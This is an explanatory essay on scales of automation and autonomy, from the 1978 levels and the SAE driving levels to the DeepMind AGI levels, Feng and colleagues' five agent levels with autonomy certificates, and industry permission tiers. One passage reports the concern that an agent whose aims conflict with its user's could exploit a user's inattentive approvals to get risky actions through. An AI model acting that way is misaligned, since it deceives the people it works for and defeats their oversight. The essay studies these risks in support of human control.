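An ordinary autopilot that holds an altitude has almost the opposite profile, since the pilot selects the altitude and the machine does the flying. Asking which of the two is more automated has no good answer until someone names a function. (Critics have since raised wider objections to ranking systems by levels at all.)

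The pilots' freedom to refuse also depends on rules outside the machine. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had obeyed a controller's instruction to descend while its TCAS was advising a climb. The other crew followed its TCAS, which was advising a descent. Aviation authorities later made it clearer that pilots should follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. Pilots could still refuse its advice, and TCAS kept the same place on the list, but they were supposed to refuse much less often.

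Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to use the model in rounds. A designer chooses a provisional level of automation for each function, then asks whether it will reduce people's workload, leave them aware of what is going on, lead them to trust the machine too much, or erode skills they may need later. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and adjusts the levels. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information if the equipment was reliable. For high-risk decisions, they advised that the computer do no more than suggest an action and leave the controller to carry it out. This limits what the computer is permitted to do, even if it is able to do more.

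### Graded levels against all-or-nothing

The engineers preferred intermediate levels because of a problem they call being out of the loop. A person who only watches an automatic system can lose track of the situation and then do badly when the system fails and she has to take over. Assigning each task wholly to the person or wholly to the machine leaves many people only watching. If people keep part of the task, they might stay alert enough to step in.

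Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested this with their own ten levels. They also divided a task into four functions, but theirs were monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each level allocates these functions differently between human and computer.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
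|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
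| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

SUPERMAN's program for removing nuts would count as batch processing here. Supervisory control has a narrower meaning than it had in 1978, since the person at level 9 normally only monitors and intervenes. The order of the levels is partly a matter of choice. The computer generates the options alone at level 7 but shares that task with the person at level 8, so moving up the scale can give some of the work back to the person.

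In the experiment, thirty people used a simulation with a radar-like screen. They had to clear moving targets in time and earned or lost points according to how they did. Endsley and Kaber varied the level of automation and made the automation fail several times, forcing participants to take over by hand. They measured the combined performance of person and computer, how well people recovered from the failures, their workload, and their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening on the screen.

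Automating implementation helped performance most, but only while everything worked. When the automation failed, people who had not been doing the implementation themselves recovered worse. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and improved situation awareness, but only slightly improved performance.

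The results partly support intermediate levels of automation. Keeping people involved in implementation helped them when the system failed, as the theory of the out-of-the-loop problem predicts. But sharing the work of generating options, which also keeps people involved, made performance worse. People also understood the situation better when the computer made the selection, the opposite of what a simple version of the theory predicts, perhaps because they had more attention left for the screen. Which function the computer took over evidently mattered more than the level of automation.

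This was a small laboratory study, and its participants did not have years of training with the equipment or passengers to protect. Airline pilots might recover from a failure better than these participants did, or worse if they are too used to reliable equipment. A later meta-analysis combined many experiments of this type, and it is better evidence than any one of them on how people's performance changes with the level of automation.

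### What the engineers used the levels for

The researchers who devised these scales were concerned with what to automate and how far, but they did not all expect a scale to help in the same way. Sheridan writes in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that critics faulted the 1978 list for giving designers no guidance on how to use it, which he and Verplank had never intended it to do. Canellas and Haga (2020), in a paper on automated vehicles, quote him saying in 2018 that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". In 2000 he had said that people took the descriptions more seriously than he expected. The list shows designers that there are options between manual and automatic, but does not tell them which to choose.

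Parasuraman and colleagues, including Sheridan, offered their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. It may be less objective than they suggested, because a level of automation that lowers a pilot's workload can also weaken her flying skills, and the model does not specify how to weigh one against the other. It does require designers to consider both before installing the machine. Parasuraman and colleagues thought this necessary because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

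In the 1978 list, a computer "decides" something when it settles a question that a person would otherwise settle. The engineers did not need a theory of agency, or to ask whether the computer had intentions or understood what it was doing, because the operator's job was the same either way. A thermostat determines whether the heating should run, runs it and normally reports to nobody, so it is close to level 10 for that one decision. A chess program that can beat any human player but only displays its recommended move is at level 4.

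Anyone can put a thermostat and an AI system at the same level on a scale of automation by finding a decision that each of them makes, but their shared level is very weak evidence that they are alike in any other way.

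## The six SAE driving levels

The best-known scale today grades a whole job, driving on public roads, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's list grades one decision at a time. SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aerospace industries, first published the scale in January 2014 as J3016. It took most of the levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added one for a car that can drive everywhere.

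The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It distinguished levels 3 and 4 more clearly and added terms for people who help a vehicle remotely, according to *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued a technically equivalent text a few months later. Work on revising the ISO text began in August 2023 but has not yet produced a new edition, according to the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

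### The driving task, the fallback and the conditions

The levels rest on three terms. The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling to others. It leaves out deciding whether to travel, when and where. J3016 therefore keeps apart the two kinds of decision that Harari's drone example runs together. (SAE allows that a taxi company may also automate the choice of routes and even destinations, but in that case the software serves purposes that the company has set.)

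The fallback is the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or the system brings the vehicle to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. A level 4 taxi with a fault might switch on its hazard lights, pull over and call for help. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, because a system that drives well when everything works may be unable to handle its own breakdown.

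The operational design domain is the conditions the maker built the system for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

### Five questions

With these terms, anyone who knows how a feature is supposed to work can find its level by asking five questions in order. The first "no" determines the level, and a feature with five yeses is level 5.

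| Question | Level if the answer is no | The person's role at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature continuously steer or control speed, responding to the traffic? | 0, no driving automation | Driver |
| Does it do both at once? | 1, driver assistance | Driver, who does the rest and supervises |
| Does it also watch the road and respond to whatever happens there? | 2, partial automation | Driver, who watches the road and supervises |
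| Does it also perform the fallback? | 3, conditional automation | Stand-in who takes over on request |
| Can it drive wherever a typical human driver could? | 4, high automation | Passenger |

The first question excludes some machines that act without a person's approval. Automatic emergency braking can stop a car before the driver has noticed the danger, but SAE puts it at level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job. It would come near the top of the 1978 list, since the computer acts first and the person finds out afterwards. Ordinary cruise control is also level 0, because it holds its speed whatever the car in front does. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from that car, is level 1.

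An SAE level applies to a driving feature while it is switched on, so one car can operate at several levels. SAE describes a car with adaptive cruise control at level 1, motorway assistance at level 2, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and self-parking at level 4. Its owner might use all four on one journey and drive the rest herself at level 0. "A level 3 car" is shorthand for a car with a level 3 feature.

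Level 5 still allows some limits on when and where a vehicle drives. A level 5 vehicle may pull over and wait in a blinding snowstorm, because a human driver could not continue either. It may also stay within the United States if the only reasons are legal or commercial.

### In what sense the levels have an order

J3016 says its levels are nominal, meaning that the numbers are names for categories, and expressly denies that they are ordinal. SAE does not want people to conclude that level 4 is better than level 2, more sophisticated, or bound to reach the market later. The warning is sensible, but the levels are ordered in one respect. Each higher level adds something to the system's share of the work and takes nothing away, so a level 3 feature does everything that defines a level 2 feature and also watches the road. J3016 also claims to provide "a step-wise progression through the levels".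 It seems fair to call the scale ordinal for the division of work between person and machine, and nominal for everything else.

The step from level 4 to level 5 doesn't fit even this description, because the system does the same work and only the conditions in which it can drive differ. SAE acknowledges that who drives and where are independent questions, and that it combined them on one scale for simplicity.

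As a result, a vehicle at a high level can be a simple machine. SAE points out that level 4 vehicles have run for decades as airport shuttles, on enclosed courses where barriers keep other traffic out. A level 3 car that can handle mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. Level 2 driver-assistance systems can steer and brake almost anywhere, on far more roads than a taxi that drives itself within one city. They can be offered so widely because a driver is there to catch what they miss.

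### The line between levels 2 and 3

SAE divides its six levels into two groups. At levels 0 to 2, a person performs part or all of the driving task, and at levels 3 to 5 the system performs all of it while switched on. Between levels 2 and 3, only one part of the task passes from the person to the system, which is watching the road and responding to it. Once the car steers and brakes by itself, that part is most of what the driver is there to do, so this small step matters to the question of whether a graded scale can contain a difference in kind.

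At level 2 the person is still driving, even with her hands in her lap. At level 3 she is what SAE calls a fallback-ready user. She can stop supervising the car and turn her attention to other things, but she must stay awake and respond when the car signals her to take over or when something obvious goes wrong, such as a burst tyre. SAE compares this to noticing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which people can do without listening for one.

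A crash in the Chinese province of Jiangxi in October 2025 shows the practical difference between levels 2 and 3. A Changan car in driver-assistance mode on an expressway failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane, and the collision killed a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that investigators named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes. Because the system was level 2, the driver was responsible for spotting the trailer, whereas at level 3 the car would have been.

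J3016 is a technical document and does not assign legal blame, but governments can use its levels to do so. In August 2026, China's industry ministry released two mandatory standards, one for level 2 and one for levels 3 and 4. The first takes effect in January 2027 and the second in July 2027. Carmakers will bear some legal responsibility at levels 3 and 4, according to City News Service. After earlier accidents, they often argued that the feature was only an assistant and that the driver had failed to pay attention.

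The same report mentions that companies had advertised "L2.9 smart driving". SAE rules out fractional levels because they make it unclear who is supposed to do what. Any level 2 feature requires the driver to watch the road throughout, but a buyer who takes 2.9 to mean "almost 3" may believe she can almost stop.

### How well people take over

Level 3 works only if the person can start driving again in time. J3016 requires the system to warn the person early enough to respond, and to keep driving for at least several seconds after the warning. SAE does not specify how many seconds, and experiments are needed to determine whether people can take over in time.

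Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, had people do something else while a simulated car drove itself, then asked them to take over either five or seven seconds before it would reach an obstacle. People who had five seconds made decisions faster but generally drove worse, so a quick reaction is not enough to show that a driver has understood the situation. People in Endsley and Kaber's experiment also recovered worse after automation had been doing the work for them.

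Without an emergency, people take much longer to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take over from an automated car travelling at 70 miles an hour on a simulated motorway, in non-urgent conditions. Their times ranged from about 2 seconds to about 26, and people who were busy with another task were typically slower. The slow responses were partly a choice, since nobody was in danger. Still, a handover timed for the average driver will be too short for the slowest ones.

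Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. People took over faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and more slowly when they had been holding a device such as a phone. The effect of practice suggests that experiments may underestimate how long level 3 drivers take to respond, because volunteers often practise several takeovers in an hour, while an owner whose car works well might not be asked to take over for weeks.

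These studies used different situations and different definitions of taking over, so they don't yield one safe number of seconds. They do support designing the car to allow extra time. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping normally gives the driver at least ten seconds after the request to take over before the car starts to stop by itself. That is more than most people in these experiments needed, but less than the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's volunteers took.

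Level 4 requires the system to reach a safe stop whenever one is necessary, without relying on anyone. SAE treats stopping in the lane after the driver fails to respond to a request as a failure mitigation strategy, separate from the fallback, so this ability doesn't make a feature level 4. A feature that can pull over safely only in some situations, such as when there is an empty hard shoulder, is also still level 3.

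### Who assigns the level

The manufacturer decides a feature's level. SAE writes that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level of a given feature. Even after seeing a car stay in its lane for a thousand miles, an inspector cannot tell from outside whether its manufacturer expects a person to be watching.

The level therefore describes how the maker intends the car and the person to share the work, and mistakes by either don't change it. A person who falls asleep at level 3 is still the fallback-ready user, even though they are failing in that role. A level 5 feature stays level 5 even if it meets one road it cannot handle. A prototype intended for level 4 is level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver supervises it the whole time. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, the level is closer to a permission than to a capability,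 though the maker is supposed to base the level on what it knows from development and testing.

This arrangement leaves room for self-interest, since a high number helps to sell cars and a low one leaves more of the responsibility with the driver. J3016 can do little to prevent this because it is voluntary, sets no requirements and does not assess safety. But its definitions let a regulator check a maker's number against the owner's manual. If the manual requires the driver to watch the road at all times, the feature is level 2 at most, even if the advertising implies a higher level.

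### Vehicles on the road in 2026

Most of the driving automation that people can buy is at level 1 or 2. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel under certain conditions, but it is level 2 because they have to keep watching the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and change lanes in city traffic, but it is also level 2 because Tesla instructs the driver to supervise it. By 2021, Tesla had told California's vehicle regulator that an earlier version was level 2. Research on product names suggests that drivers feel less responsible for safety when a system's name contains "auto" than when it contains "assist", so a name like "Full Self-Driving" may weaken the effect of the word "Supervised".

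Level 3 has reached few private cars. Mercedes-Benz began selling one such system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022. It performed the whole driving task in dense motorway traffic, at first up to 60 kilometres an hour, and the driver could look away from the road but had to stay ready to take over. Drive Pilot worked on fewer roads and at lower speeds than Tesla's system, but it is classed at a higher level because it monitored the road itself, which Tesla leaves to the driver.

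Waymo's driverless taxis, which carry passengers in several American cities, are the standard example of level 4. In *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, an explainer for the technology site Engadget, Božović (2026) assumes they are level 4 and asks why level 5 is so hard to reach. Waymo limits where its cars operate, and if those limits reflect what the technology can do, the cars are not level 5.

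A level 4 car can still get help from a person. In one of SAE's examples, a taxi stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to continue. The car still does all of the driving, so it remains at level 4. Two level 4 taxi fleets could therefore differ a good deal in autonomy if one asks for help every few miles and the other hardly ever does. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group affiliated with SAE, published guidance on how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants (AVSC 2026).

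Tesla's taxi service is harder to classify. It opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat. Tesla calls its goal "unsupervised" driving, which is not an SAE term. The employee's presence does not prove that the service is at level 2, because a level 4 system being tested may also have a supervisor on board. An empty front seat would not prove that it is at level 4 either. If someone in a control room had to be ready to take over the driving on request, the system would be level 3, and if that person had to watch the road continuously, it would be level 2. An outsider would need to know who performs the fallback to determine the level, and passengers cannot see that.

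SAE does not call any of these vehicles autonomous. It notes that roboticists use the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, whereas some driving systems depend on outside help for important functions. It adds that in law autonomy means self-government, and that even the most advanced systems do not govern themselves, because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. The point about algorithms is weak, since every computer program runs on them, including any that Harari would call an agent. The point about commands is better, because a passenger or a taxi company decides where the car goes. Harari could answer that the car still decides when to overtake and when to brake for a pedestrian, and SAE would agree, since its definitions give those decisions to the system from level 3 upwards.

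## Levels for general AI and for AI agents

SAE could reduce its levels to five questions because drivers and engineers largely agree on what driving involves. A language model has no single job like driving. Researchers at Google DeepMind still hoped that levels could do for AI what the driving levels had done for cars, and in 2023 they published *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.

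Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) first compared nine existing definitions of AGI. The one in OpenAI's charter begins with "highly autonomous systems", which excludes any system that waits for orders, however capable it is. Morris and colleagues preferred to define AGI by what a system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it, so they graded ability and autonomy in separate tables.

### Performance and generality

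The first table has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill, so for writing English the comparison is only with literate, fluent adults. Generality is the range of tasks the system can handle.

| Performance | Narrow: a clearly defined task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
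| 0. No AI | Calculator software | People doing odd jobs through an online service such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | The spelling and grammar checker Grammarly | None in 2023 |
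| 4. Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5. Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None in 2023 |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at level 2 but did most other tasks, including mathematics, at level 1, so Morris and colleagues rated it level 1 overall. They made these ratings in September 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

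Newer systems are difficult to rate because the grid does not include a test. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks a general system must master or how many, though they expected the share to be very high and probably below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of ways to settle claims about AGI, adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail and that there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels. Two careful people could therefore rate the same model one level apart without either being wrong.

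A system may also perform worse in use than its rating suggests. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. They thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users could not write prompts that produced its best images.

### "Tool" and "agent" as two steps on one scale

The second table describes who does what when a person works with an AI system. Its last column gives the ability that Morris and colleagues thought likely to make each arrangement workable.

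| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Ability it probably needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1. AI as a Tool | The person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Reading a sign with a translation app | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. AI as a Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
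| 3. AI as a Collaborator | The person and the AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training at chess with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. AI as an Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Using AI to make scientific discoveries | Expert AGI |
| 5. AI as an Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | An autonomous personal assistant, which did not yet exist | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

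"Tool" and "agent" are two levels on the same scale here. Greater ability "unlocks" the higher levels, in the paper's term, but nobody has to use them. Even if cars could drive themselves everywhere, someone who is learning to drive or enjoys driving might want a car that leaves all the driving to them.

Level 5 depends on more than how people and the AI divide the work. Morris and colleagues assume that an AI at this level can act as people would want without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. On a strict reading, a reckless program that someone leaves running unattended is not at level 5. It does not fit a lower level either, because nobody is guiding it.

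Morris and colleagues also use "Agent" much more narrowly than Harari does. His main example is a social media feed, but they put sophisticated recommendation systems at level 2, "Consultant", three levels below "Agent". They still list radicalisation and targeted manipulation among the risks of level 2, so they and Harari could agree about what the feed did to its users while disagreeing about whether to call it an agent.

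### What Google DeepMind changed in 2026

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a second framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), with Morris among its authors. It still compares AI with people but replaces the single level with a profile of ten scores. Eight are for basic abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two are for problem solving and social cognition, which each combine several of the eight.

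The proposed method scores a system in three stages. Testers first give it many tasks for each ability, using unpublished questions that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of people. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each ability.

Since 2023, the comparison group has changed to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, whatever their skills. For a specialised task such as translating contracts, this group is much easier to beat than trained translators. A system could therefore score above the median on all ten abilities and still fall short of "Competent" on the older grid.

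Burnell and colleagues also want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that this has an odd result, like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when someone hands her a calculator.

A profile suits current AI models because their abilities are uneven. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe models that match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), from a different group, also divides intelligence into ten domains, but combines them into a percentage of what a well-educated adult can do. It puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. The percentage makes progress easy to follow but doesn't show where a model fails, such as in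 long-term memory, which the paper identifies as a severe weakness.

The ten abilities do not include autonomy, and Burnell and colleagues leave a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, to be measured separately. The list does include setting goals and planning, as executive functions, so it treats some of what theorists require of an agent as abilities that come in degrees. Metacognition and executive functions resemble two of the conditions on Margaryan's list, self-reflexivity and self-reactiveness, at least if her conditions concern how a system functions. Good tests of metacognition and executive functions were scarce. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five neglected abilities, including these two.

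### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by asking what the user still does. Their five levels take their names from the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (In the DeepMind scale the consultant is the AI. Here it is the person.)

To show that the levels do not depend on ability, they apply all five to the same agent, user and request. The agent is a capable model that can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks it to help her understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

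**Level 1, operator.** The user plans and does the research herself, while the agent watches and offers help. When she opens a search engine, it suggests queries. When she reads a report, she can press a button for a summary. When she opens a code editor to chart data, the agent suggests code completions. It carries out only what she has requested or approved.

**Level 2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. She assigns it the reading and handles the hypotheses and data analysis herself. They work in parallel on a shared document. When the agent finds a paywalled article, it tells her, and she decides to skip it. If it starts repeating searches or citing papers that don't exist, she can take over its work.

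**Level 3, consultant.** The agent now does most of the planning and the work, and asks for her opinion as it goes. She says it should leave the data until she has seen its research questions, and it rewrites the plan. She can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to edit its work or take control.

**Level 4, approver.** The agent shows her its plan but doesn't wait for comments. Before it starts, she chooses which actions need her permission. After that, it contacts her only before an important step or when it cannot proceed, for instance because a tool needs a password. It chooses the datasets and the report format itself, but asks her to confirm the format. A level 3 agent might have asked what kind of report she wanted.

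At Level 5, the user is an observer. The agent turns a request into a finished report, with code and charts, and solves problems on its own along the way. The user can read its log and shut it down with an emergency switch, but cannot give it any other input.

At each step, the agent takes on some duties and the user's means of control change, from editing the work directly, to sending comments, to giving or refusing permission, to switching the agent off. The user in this scheme can also be another AI agent. For example, a chatbot that sends a medical question to a specialised agent is that agent's user.

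### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision because the model, the tools and the request stayed the same from level 1 to level 5. They object to treating high autonomy as the natural result of high ability, though they do not deny that ability influences autonomy. They argue that a very capable model can be just as useful at level 1, for example to someone trying to learn a skill.

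A developer can make almost any agent ask for approval more often. Giving a weak agent more independence is just as easy technically, but on the economics request the agent would probably produce a poor report, since small errors accumulate over many steps when nobody corrects them. Feng and colleagues say that less capable agents can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. Nearly any developer can set an agent to Level 5, but for a demanding task that is sensible only with a good enough model.

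Users also affect how autonomously an agent operates. Claude Code's users can turn off its requests for approval, and an approver who clicks "yes" without reading is close to an observer, whatever the developer intended. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at level 4. They also worry that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention to get risky actions approved.

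### Autonomy certificates

If developers choose an agent's autonomy, other people need a way to find out what they chose. Feng and colleagues propose a digital certificate stating the highest level at which an agent will operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. It would work as follows:

1. The developer picks a level and writes an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, in which a developer argues that a system is safe in a particular setting.
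2. The developer gives the case and a private, working copy of the agent to an outside body. This could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company.
3. That body runs its own unpublished tests to check the claims in the case.
4. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate for that level. If it fails, the developer can submit a revised agent or a revised case.
5. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's technical description, where other developers and other agents can read it.
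6. When the agent gets a new tool or moves to a new environment, the developer applies again. Small changes could go through faster.

SAE lets manufacturers assign the level themselves, with no outside test, so certificates would leave less room for wishful labelling. They would also help people combine agents. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions from each other, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it or trace its mistakes.

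A certificate would not show that an agent is safe. Feng and colleagues note that some companies treat an AI's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. A level 4 agent that fails a test of this ability only because it needs one click from a user is about as risky as a level 5 agent that passes, even though the level 5 agent looks more dangerous.

Adjustable settings would also complicate certification. A certificate states a maximum level of autonomy, so a developer whose customers can switch off approvals would presumably need one for the higher level, even if most customers left approvals on.

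### Assisted evaluation

A certifying body would need a way to measure autonomy. The usual benchmarks count how many tasks an agent completes alone, but they give little information about when it involves its user. Feng and colleagues suggest an assisted evaluation, in which a person or another AI is available to help. The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the tasks without help. If the agent reaches the mark, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, the helper approves or rejects its actions, as a level 4 user would, and the agent tries again. If it still falls short, the helper adds feedback and advice, as at level 3, and continues down through the levels, keeping a record throughout. The agent's level depends on the kind of help it was getting when it first passed.

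Suppose an agent completes 65% of the tasks alone, 72% with approvals and 85% with a consultant's advice. It is at level 3 if the pass mark is 80%, level 4 if it is 70% and level 5 if it is 60%. The level depends heavily on the pass mark, so a certificate would have to state it. Testing can also take a lot of work, since an agent that turns out to be at level 1 needs five rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest that testers start at the level they expect and move up or down as needed.

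The procedure only partly fits Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy, which is how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user. The test measures the least help the agent needs. An agent built to ask for advice at every stage, but able to carry on sensibly when nobody answers, would pass the first round and count as level 5, though in daily use its user is a consultant. A weak agent that gives users no way to advise it would fail the first round and could not benefit from the rest. The test would therefore partly measure ability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. To capture how the agent was designed to work, the tester would also have to record how often it asked for help it didn't need.

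### Four scales side by side

All these schemes grade autonomy on a single scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, adds scales for efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its surroundings, and goal complexity is how intricate a goal it can pursue. Generality has six steps because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think Morris and colleagues were wrong to reduce it to narrow or general. The "principal" in the table is whoever the system acts for.

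| Step | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal, so is not an agent | Can do nothing in any field |
| 1 | Does one task, with the rest under direct oversight | Pursues one goal directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several tasks, with the principal ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a longer sequence of actions | Masters a group of similar tasks |
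| 3 | Does most tasks, with the principal's input on critical points | Breaks a goal into sub-goals | Works in several different fields |
| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances | Balances many difficult sub-goals | Works in most fields of human thought |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Can also create goals of its own | Does every mental task that people can |

The autonomy column adapts the SAE levels. Efficacy depends on both the strength of the agent's effects and where they occur. A minor effect scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it reaches the world only through people, and 3 if the agent acts on physical objects. In each setting, a substantial effect scores one point more than a minor one, and a comprehensive effect scores two points more. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in all three settings.

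Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then profile four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo can only place stones on a simulated board and Claude can operate a computer. The car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on three scales but lower on generality, because it can only drive. Scores change when developers add tools or memory to a system, or connect it to a service with millions of users, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing agents regularly. They offer their scales as a first attempt and say measuring these properties consistently will need more work.

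Only the top step of goal complexity depends on where an agent's goals come from. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the user makes the first request even at level 5, so there is no level for an agent that sets its own tasks. Such an agent would be a strong case of what Harari means by deciding for itself.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) instead puts all systems on one scale, from fixed automation at level 0, through language models with tools at level 1, to full AGI at level 4. Each level has numerical conditions. Fixed automation must score at least 0.95 for autonomy on its scripted tasks, while level 1 requires only 0.5 on bounded tasks. A script that runs unattended can therefore score higher for autonomy than an AI agent one level above it. The agent ranks higher because it plans and uses several tools, so the scale doesn't rank systems by autonomy,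 despite its name.

### Whether anyone should build the top level

In 2025 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people grows as they give up control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come close to this view, calling full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are significantly limited and its behaviour reliably matches what people want. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that such autonomy might be justified where the agent works in a sealed environment or where people would only make the result worse.

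The three groups disagree less than a ban and two sets of exceptions might suggest, but what a ban covered would depend heavily on whose definition of the top level it used. A level 5 agent on the DeepMind scale knows when to consult people, but Feng and colleagues would put such an agent at level 4 or lower, because their level 5 agents have no means of consulting anyone.

### Capability and permission in practice

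According to Zheng and colleagues in July 2026, ExxonMobil's reviewers start from the highest permission level that a system's capability rating (C1 to C5) allows and ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they try a lower level. If the risk is still too high at the lowest level, A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

The company describes the five permission levels by how involved the person is. At A1, "hands on", the person calls the system for small tasks. At A2, "instructions on", the system only gives advice. At A3, "eyes on", it acts under the person's supervision. At A4, "mind on", the person sets goals and limits but doesn't approve the steps. At A5, "mind off", people write the policies and the system works within them. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at A3 or below.

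They describe two systems that the company gives less autonomy than they can handle. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could plan and carry out the whole repair alone, so reviewers rated it C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems rely on. The other helps engineers with about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only give advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The company could change either permission later without rating the system's ability again.

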